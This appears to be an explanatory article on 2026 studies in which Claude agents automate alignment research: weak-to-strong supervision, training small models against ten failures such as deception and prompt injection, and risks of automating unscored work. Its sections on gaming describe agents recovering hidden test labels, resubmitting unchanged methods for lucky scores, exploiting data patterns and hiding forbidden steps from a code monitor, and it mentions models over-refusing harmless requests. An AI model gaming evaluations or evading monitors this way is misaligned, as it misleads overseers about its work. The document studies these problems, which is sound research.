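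Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. Each started with code for several known methods. The correct labels were on a remote server, so to test an idea, an agent trained the student and sent the student's predictions to the server, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. Wen and colleagues kept the posts and code outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

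After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the study's researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on the same data, and their best result was 0.23. With the invented accuracies above, these two scores correspond to 81.4% and 66.6%.

### Was it a fair comparison?

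The two researchers had a narrower task than the agents. They tuned methods from earlier papers, such as training the student only on labels the teacher was confident about, or training it to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The agents could combine such methods or invent new ones, and they started with the researchers' code. The researchers' result of 0.23 therefore shows how well known methods work with careful tuning, but it is much weaker evidence of what two researchers could have invented with the same freedom. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, accordingly describe the study as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

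The agents also put in more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. *Takes on automating alignment*, an April post on LessWrong, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but nobody has tested it. Even if it is, the two researchers would have needed about seven weeks to match the agents' hours, so the agents saved a lot of time.

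A more serious problem is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. A held-out test is supposed to check only the final result. If researchers consult it throughout a project, they end up choosing methods that suit its particular questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 2023 study had a milder version of this problem, because Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

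Luck across repeated submissions could explain some of the agents' gain, but far from all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent makes 100 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 75%, on a test of 1,000 questions. If the errors were independent, the luckiest submission would score about 3.4 percentage points too high. With a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, that would add 0.17 to the agent's PGR.

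The main result also comes from a single dataset. Wen and colleagues built two others, in which the student judges whether a piece of code or a solution to a math problem is correct. They saved these for later checks because the agents found too many ways to solve them without using the teacher.

### EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods

One of the better methods, EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher as more reliable on some examples than on others, and uses the strong model's own opinion to estimate which are which:

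1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of the two replies is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. Three wordings give six answers, each with a degree of confidence.
2. For each example, note how confident the teacher was, which way the strong model leaned on average, how much its six answers varied, and whether it agreed with the teacher.
3. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples like this one. There are no correct labels to compare with, so the method looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
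4. Combine the strong model's opinion with the teacher's label to get a new probability that each reply is the better one.
5. Train the strong model on these probabilities, after making them sharper where they are confident and softer where they are not.
6. Use the newly trained model's opinion to estimate the teacher's errors again, and calculate new probabilities. The method does two rounds of this.

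The name comes from expectation–maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden facts and improving the model that guesses them. The fourth step is Bayes' rule. If the teacher has chosen reply B, then

P(A is better) = a × P(teacher chooses B when A is better) / [ a × P(teacher chooses B when A is better) + (1 − a) × P(teacher chooses B when B is better) ]

where a is the probability that the strong model gave to A. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance, and the teacher disagrees and chooses B. The result depends on how reliable the teacher is on this kind of example (all numbers are invented):

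| Teacher chooses B when B is better | Teacher chooses B when A is better | New chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 11% |
| 80% | 40% | 54% |
| 55% | 50% | 68% |

When a reliable teacher disagrees with the strong model, the result clearly favors the teacher's answer. In the last row, the teacher is barely better than a coin toss, so the result stays close to the strong model's original 70%.

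The agents seem to have adapted a known idea here, since Burns and colleagues had listed modeling label errors among the common ways to learn from unreliable labels. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but singled out one, Overlap Density, as alien. It trains the student on only half of the examples, and prefers those where the teacher's label fits how the strong model already groups similar examples. It also favors labels with moderate uncertainty, on the theory that very confident labels may come from a shortcut and very uncertain ones are mostly noise. Its PGR was 0.75.

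The agents' methods grew more complex at first as PGR rose, but PGR then kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. The agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the ones that didn't.

The 2023 warning about pretraining applies to EM Posterior because the method relies heavily on the strong model's own judgments. Qwen's pretraining data probably included many human judgments about what makes an answer helpful, so its judgments of chat replies are somewhat useful even before further training. A strong model's judgments at that stage might be much less reliable on questions that no person has ever answered well.

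### Vague directions beat both none and detailed ones

Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without the vague starting directions to test whether they mattered. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR of just under 0.7.

The second team's ideas soon narrowed to a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

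H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three work on one other family, it is about 0.9 bits. Different starting points kept the entropy from falling sharply.

Agents did much worse in one set of trials that gave them more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific research ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool again contained too much self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice after an agent had committed to them. Since Claude had written the ideas, these trials don't show that human ideas would do harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later found that starting agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve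 their results.

The prescribed sequence of steps also held the agents back, because it moved them from a plan to a full training run before they had checked the assumption behind the idea. For similar reasons, Wen and colleagues argue against search algorithms that pick the next idea by score alone. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, such an algorithm may drop the idea, while an agent can read the training log, change the setting and try again. The evidence on workflows and prepared ideas comes from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

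The agents also did better with a complete copy of everyone's findings in their own sandbox than with a search tool. When searching, they tended to type in a few keywords, so they missed results they hadn't thought to look for.

People prepared the problem, the score and the datasets, and neither team could have started without them. People also proposed research directions, but these mattered less, since the team without directions still made most of the progress. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, therefore understates what people did when it calls proposing directions their only meaningful role.

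### Other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two methods that the agents had found on the chat data also worked on math and code. They could adjust settings but not add or remove parts. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. This second method depends on the strong model's untrained answers, which are much less accurate for code than for math.

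The math result is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement. They hadn't developed the method on that dataset, so its score there can't come from hundreds of attempts at the same test questions or from quirks in the chat data. But two methods are a small sample, and only one worked on both datasets.

The other trial was on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than Qwen, with Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. According to the full report, the method tested was a version of EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on a production model, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method failed in this trial, and Anthropic also calls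 the tested method the agents' most effective.

EM Posterior failed on Anthropic's data because the strong model had hardly any preference between the two replies when it had to name one immediately. When the model is close to 50–50, the result of Bayes' rule depends almost entirely on the teacher's label. In the middle row of the table above, if the strong model gave A a 50% chance instead of 70%, the combined chance would be only 33%, and the teacher's choice would stand. The method would leave nearly all of the teacher's mistakes in place. Wen and colleagues suspect that they could have drawn out stronger preferences, for instance by letting the model reason before it answered, but they didn't try this.

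Searching on small models saves money, but it can discard good ideas as well as produce ones that don't transfer to larger models. For example, approaches that involved reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small Qwen models, so the agents had little reason to pursue them. Those approaches might work on a more capable model.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of reward hacking:

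- exploiting patterns in the math and coding data that gave away the answers
- training many versions that differed only by chance and keeping the luckiest
- recovering some of the hidden test labels from the scorer's responses
- running the code in the coding task to see whether it was correct, so that neither model had to judge it

Running the code defeats the purpose of this study, because the coding task stands in for questions that nobody can check so easily. It would be sensible in ordinary software work.

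Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, even though they had worked to remove exploitable patterns from the data. When they blocked one hack, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

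The usual check for overfitting, which tests a method on somewhat different data where shortcuts should stop working, also failed in the math and coding tasks. Methods that relied on shortcuts still scored well on the separate test questions because these contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing their ideas on new ones. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results. People could still do that in this study, and understanding a solution took them far less time than inventing it would have.

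Other researchers have also seen agents game their scores. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and competed on a leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and had made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. Another had stopped using the public test and was working directly against the hidden one.

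In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, and make it survive further training. Their first attempts already got the highest possible score, so they made up harder tests and used them to develop backdoors that lasted. A repeat of the run went much the same way. The Arcadia researchers think the agents pursued the real purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. Two runs of one task are too few to establish that, but they suggest that pursuing a score can limit what agents achieve even when none of them cheats.

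Telling an agent what the score is for may not stop it from trying for a lucky result. A reader who commented on Arcadia's post had allowed Claude 20 submissions for an image-processing problem and told it that only a separate, hidden test mattered. Claude spent its last 13 submissions on versions of one algorithm that differed only in their random starting values. The reader suggested having the agent submit written instructions, which a second agent would carry out for the score. People could then read the method, and a lucky run would be harder to pass on.

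### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose results can be scored, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding data, models and measures on which agents can make progress without overfitting. Their project supports this, since an agent-hour cost only $22, but two of the three datasets that people had carefully built were too easy to exploit to use in the main experiment.

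Anthropic also argues that agents may not need much research taste, the ability to sense which ideas will work, if they can try very many ideas cheaply. The agents succeeded in directions where the researchers had expected failure. But trying many ideas can replace taste only if something reliably picks out the good results, so this argument also depends on the quality of the evaluation.

*Takes on automating alignment* proposes that researchers turn more alignment problems into tasks with a score. For example, an agent could look for the training data that makes a model misbehave and be scored on how much the misbehavior falls per example removed. The post also recommends keeping the validation data out of the agents' reach and planting traps that would reveal cheating. It is uncertain how far this can go, because most alignment research has no such score, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt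 that human judgment is a safe substitute. When Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents two open research questions without a score to optimize, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it might eventually help with such questions. If a method worked across many fields, people could use it to train a model to judge work that has no clear right answer, such as a research plan. They could train the model on imperfect human judgments and hope that it became a better judge than the people who made those judgments. But without correct labels for research plans, they couldn't calculate PGR to check whether it had.

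## August 2026: agents train models to reduce ten alignment failures

In April, Claude agents raised one score on one research problem. On August 28, 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and two co-authors published a test of whether similar agents could also correct known model flaws, such as sycophancy and deception. Chen led the work in Anthropic's fellows program, and the co-authors, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had both worked on the April study.

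Many of these flaws already have public benchmarks, so a program can score an attempted fix. Chen and colleagues picked ten flaws and matched each with a small open model that clearly had it. For example, Gemma 2 2B can say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but may give a different answer if the user offers a $200 tip for hearing what they want to hear.

### From literature survey to leaderboard

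For each failure, four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the published methods and wrote a short recipe for each one. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Each of them repeated these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose one idea.
2. Describe the method in a short paper that covers the reasoning, the training objective, the data and at least five earlier works. The system froze this paper before any results existed, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the outcome.
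3. Submit the code to two monitors. One rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained the target model on text from Claude or another larger model. The other checked that the code did what the paper described.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Hand the trained model to a separate program, which scored it and posted the result on a shared leaderboard.
6. Start again in a fresh session, with a memory file of past attempts.

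Without the ban on text from larger models, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude. That would probably have worked, but this method wouldn't help align a model that has no better model to copy.

The agents knew which benchmarks would be used for evaluation and how the untrained model scored on them, but they never saw the test questions. In April, agents had recovered some hidden labels by submitting predictions, whereas here they submitted a trained model and received only overall scores.

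People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Within those limits, the agents decided what to try and how to interpret each result, so they had about as much autonomy as the agents in April.

### Share of the gap closed

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

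Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.46. The ordinary average would be 0.52. If the model had made no progress on C, the ordinary average would still be 0.35, but the geometric mean would be 0. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

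In April, the top of the scale was the accuracy the strong model reached with correct labels. Here the top is a perfect score, which a model with 2 billion parameters may never reach, so closing 40% of the gap could be a good result.

### Results for the ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Model trained | Larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
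| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups of people | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B |
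| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's beliefs | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |

The table doesn't show which failures are hardest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. The geometric mean also hides large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback and 33% on a second one. Its geometric mean across three benchmarks was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

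### Did the improvements carry over?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents by storing it in files the agents' accounts could not read. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Some held-out benchmarks were close to the ones the agents could see. The one for power seeking, for example, used other text adventures from the same collection. The one for prompt injection was quite different, because it tested an agent that uses tools instead of a chatbot that answers questions.

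A good result on a held-out benchmark did not always mean that a method worked in general. In a side experiment, one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one, but only 2% on one of the two benchmarks that the main experiment had also used. On the other, it made the model worse (−12%).

Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, got similar results. All three raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should work on as many benchmarks at once as possible, since nobody can tell beforehand which one will lead to a general fix.

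They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. For this test they chose the leading method with the best held-out score on the small model, which somewhat biases the result in the method's favor. But several of the larger models came from a different family, which makes the transfer more impressive. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small for a commercial model.

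The cleanest test was an audit with Petri, because nobody had used Petri's scores to choose a method. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. These are Petri's scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
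| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Close to the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods were hardly better than average ones in these audits. Perhaps the methods had already gained all they could from the benchmarks, or models this small can't get much safer. Chen and colleagues also think the returns may have been steady but too small to detect with four methods per failure.

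By the same formula, with 1 as the perfect Petri score, the winner closed 86% of the gap for prompt injection, about as much as on the benchmarks (79%). For deception, it closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Petri is a harsher test because it grades the worst moment of a conversation, but the difference is still large. A model that has mostly stopped lying on benchmark questions can still lie fairly often in a conversation designed to elicit lies.

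### The cost to other abilities

Safety training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so the system disqualified methods that clearly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. According to Anthropic, the fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. If each model had been equally likely to improve or worsen, all ten would have worsened only about once in a thousand times. The winning model for reward hacking, which had the best score of all, also lost 10 points in mathematics.

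These methods passed because the check was coarse. With 200 test questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. A method failed only if the margins before and after training didn't overlap, which requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they stayed the same. The web version of their report describes capability as "largely" preserved, but the PDF's abstract omits that word.

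### 28 researchers against 150 attempts

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. They had to follow the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and write up their ideas, but they had to come up with the ideas themselves. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained models with them.

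The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The relative difference was smaller on deception, where the agents closed 82%. Anthropic describes that result as 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts the proposal at about 68%.

Anthropic's headline figures for deception are further apart, at 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals, good and bad. A fair comparison would use either the best or the average for both groups.

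The researchers also couldn't fix their plans after submitting them, because they never saw a score, whereas an agent team tried about 150 methods and learned from each result. For some of the alignment failures, every human idea scored zero, which can happen when a promising method has one bad setting or makes no progress on one benchmark. The agents' result is also slightly inflated, because the best of about 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

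The agents' success seems to have depended heavily on iteration. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best one. At an even pace of 150 methods in 48 hours, a team would have tried about 27 by then. So on these failures, the best of a few untested human ideas was better than the agents' first couple of dozen attempts. Researchers with the same chance to experiment might well have stayed ahead for longer, but nobody has run that comparison.

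Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest either, but as support for letting agents find methods that people then refine.

Cost is the agents' clearest advantage. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea cost up to $1,200 before any testing. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five could test about 150 ideas in 48 hours for about $960, plus the cost of the GPUs.

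### Two similar fixes for deception

The best human idea for reducing deception and the best agent method take the same basic approach. Both ask the model a question without pressure, keep its honest answer, and train it to give that answer under pressure too. For example, a model that says "Canberra" when asked plainly is trained to give the same answer to the user who offers a $200 tip.

The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. The agent identified a risk that a model trained to resist whatever a user adds to a question might also contradict true statements or ignore harmless requests, such as a word limit. To prevent this, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. The agent also added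 examples in which the model should follow a formatting request.

This research design is careful and addresses a real problem in the area the human proposal covers, though that proposal also included true statements as controls. The differences are the kind of refinements a researcher might well have made after seeing some results.

### Human ideas as a starting point

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as their starting point and 30 times without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then change it or move on to something better. Both sets of runs reached similar scores.

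The researchers then gave the five agents in a team different human ideas, to widen the search. On jailbreaks, this made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. These teams did no better than teams that shared one idea or had none.

In April, by contrast, agents with assigned directions made faster progress than agents without them. The results are compatible because the April directions were vague hints, while the August agents were given complete proposals. Detailed ideas didn't help in April either, although Claude wrote those. The August agents also began by surveying the literature, which may have given them what the hints provided in April.

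The problems also differ. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have well-known remedies, so a team that quickly settles on the standard one may lose little. Settling early is riskier on a problem like weak-to-strong supervision, where the known methods did poorly. The August result comes from far more runs, but it probably applies best to well-studied problems.

It also doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that both groups read the same published research, nearly all of it presumably written by people. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the literature survey closed 29% of the gap, and agents without it closed 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

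### What the agents proposed

The agents mostly used published techniques and adjusted them over many attempts. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it had started to score higher.

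The winning method for reducing sycophancy added a step to the standard approach. While the model wrote its training answers, the agent's code steered the model's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy. The resulting answers were less sycophantic, and the model then learned to give them without steering.

Restricted runs on sycophancy showed which part of a method mattered most:

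| What the agents could change | Best result |
|---|---|
| Any part of the method | 26.4% |
| The data, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| The choice of public data, with standard fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with standard fine-tuning | 4.5% |

So better data alone achieved little here, and most of the gain came from the training objective. The comparison again covers one run of each kind, on one failure.

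The agents stuck to familiar ideas partly because nothing pushed them to try others. In two further runs, a judge model approved only ideas that it rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the score rose from 23% to 34%, but in the Petri audit the new method was barely safer than no training and less safe than the conventional method. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the new method did much better in the audit. The benchmark score did not predict which method would do better in the audit's conversations in either run.

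### Ten failures at once

Correcting one flaw can make another worse, and the main experiments would not have detected this. Chen and colleagues therefore had agents work on ten failures together. The list differed partly from the one in the main experiments and included self-harm and child safety. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two models, which had 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight GPUs, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours per model. Training all 1,601 methods in the main experiments had taken about 800 hours.

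Petri supplied the score this time. Since a single failure without progress would have reduced the plain geometric mean to zero, Chen and colleagues used

score = (number of failures improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gap closed on those failures

The best methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger. Reducing one failure often did not worsen the others. About a third of the submissions for the smaller model reduced all ten failures, as did well over half of those for the larger model.

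The main conflict was between safety and usefulness, because a model can avoid most harmful answers by refusing more requests. The highest-scoring submission for the smaller model reached 48%, more than twice the winning submission's score, but the system rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger Claude

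In all these experiments, a strong model improved weaker ones. To help align its successors, AI will have to improve models stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Sonnet 5 had less freedom than the other agents. It could create training data but not propose new training methods, a restriction meant to keep each attempt quick and cheap. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

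It is surprising that data alone was enough, given how little it reduced sycophancy in the small model. A large model may need fewer examples to change its behavior. The large model had also already been trained on some alignment-related data, so Sonnet 5 may have partly brought out what the model had learned before.

The comparison with the released model favors Sonnet 5 because it could check each attempt against the audit and keep the best. The audit was therefore no longer the independent test it had been for the small models. Anthropic's own training also has to deal with far more than ten failures, so its claim that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure is hard to interpret.

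Still, this was a clear advance on the April result, in which a method the agents developed had no measurable effect on a production model. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) described the study as an early look at AI models training other AI models. The phrase "self-improving AI" fits the Sonnet 5 trial best, but people still chose the training method, the failures to reduce and the checks. Sonnet 5 was also improving another model's behavior, and the trial made neither model a better researcher.

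### How often the agents cheated

After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approved the code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

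The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning. Later models may not. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

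### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks partly for safety. Bowkis and colleagues had argued in May that agents under pressure to do well will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. An agent scored by a benchmark doesn't have to convince a reviewer. But it can exploit what the benchmark fails to measure, and the surprising sycophancy method, which scored higher but did poorly in the audit, may be an example. People found the discrepancy only because they also had a different test.

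Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to raise. Begeek's *Anthropic confie la recherche sur l'IA à… une IA* (2026), a French report on the study, also gives this dependence on good benchmarks as its main reservation. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could help here too, for instance by turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test, or by predicting which failures the next generation of models will have.

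Other failures may appear only when an agent has worked on a task for days. An experiment that takes days can't be repeated 150 times in a weekend, so Chen and colleagues expect progress on such failures to be slower. They worry that capabilities will then improve faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They also didn't test whether their fixes survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through.

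Anthropic has released the code for the agents' setup, so other groups can try it on failures and benchmarks of their own.

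## 2026: research tasks that no score can judge

In Anthropic's April and August 2026 studies, the agents had a score to raise. In May, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automating alignment work that has no such score could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI involved is trying to deceive anyone.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack them, so reasonable experts may disagree.

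People can train an AI on a fuzzy task if they can judge the results reliably. Nobody can write down an exact rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, for example, but people can still recognize one and check an AI's answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but when reviewers all err in the same direction, it only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

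Whole fields have made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Physicists correct these errors because their hypotheses are easy to test. In alignment research, a company might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

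The decision to release the next model would depend on an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps assess the next, so one wrong assessment could undermine all later ones.

### Does the proxy measure alignment?

Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Giving it that chance would be unsafe, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, models with implanted flaws and probes of a model's activations. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about whether the model would do serious harm.

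In the August study, the winning fix for deception did much better on benchmarks than in a Petri audit. No calculation can determine which result better predicts how the model will behave with users, or whether either result would hold for a far more capable model.

The best recent models can judge a proxy when they can compare it with reality. In Import AI, Clark describes a test in which an agent estimates a material's thermal properties using a simulator that may be wrong, for example because it leaves out a glued joint in the real sample. When the simulator omitted real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and they succeeded by measuring where the simulator was accurate and where it wasn't. Nobody can safely make the equivalent measurement in alignment research.

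### Ten papers with one shared mistake

Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, for example that training mainly selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

Suppose a company starts with a 20% estimate that the model is scheming, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Each paper reports no sign of scheming, a result three times as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one (all these numbers are invented). If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds by three:

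odds of scheming after n papers = 0.25 × (1/3)ⁿ

Now suppose that all the papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test as easily as a safe one, and the papers are worthless as evidence. The odds are then

0.25 × [ 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1 ]

| Number of papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
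|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, a company that treats them as independent will estimate the risk at about one in 236,000, when it is really one in 41. Another hundred papers of the same kind would leave the real risk at one in 41. Only a test of the assumption the papers share could lower it much further.

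Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are harder to spot because they come from agents that may have the same weights and training, or from human reviewers who may have the same biases. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

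Engineers can map known dependencies between pieces of evidence in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network, but they can't include a dependency that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, so that people have less to check. The new papers would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. However, if the original papers share a mistake, the new ones could repeat it and still score perfectly.

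### Steering a body of research

Someone also has to decide which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Breadth affects the calculation above because agents that all take the same approach are more likely to share an assumption.

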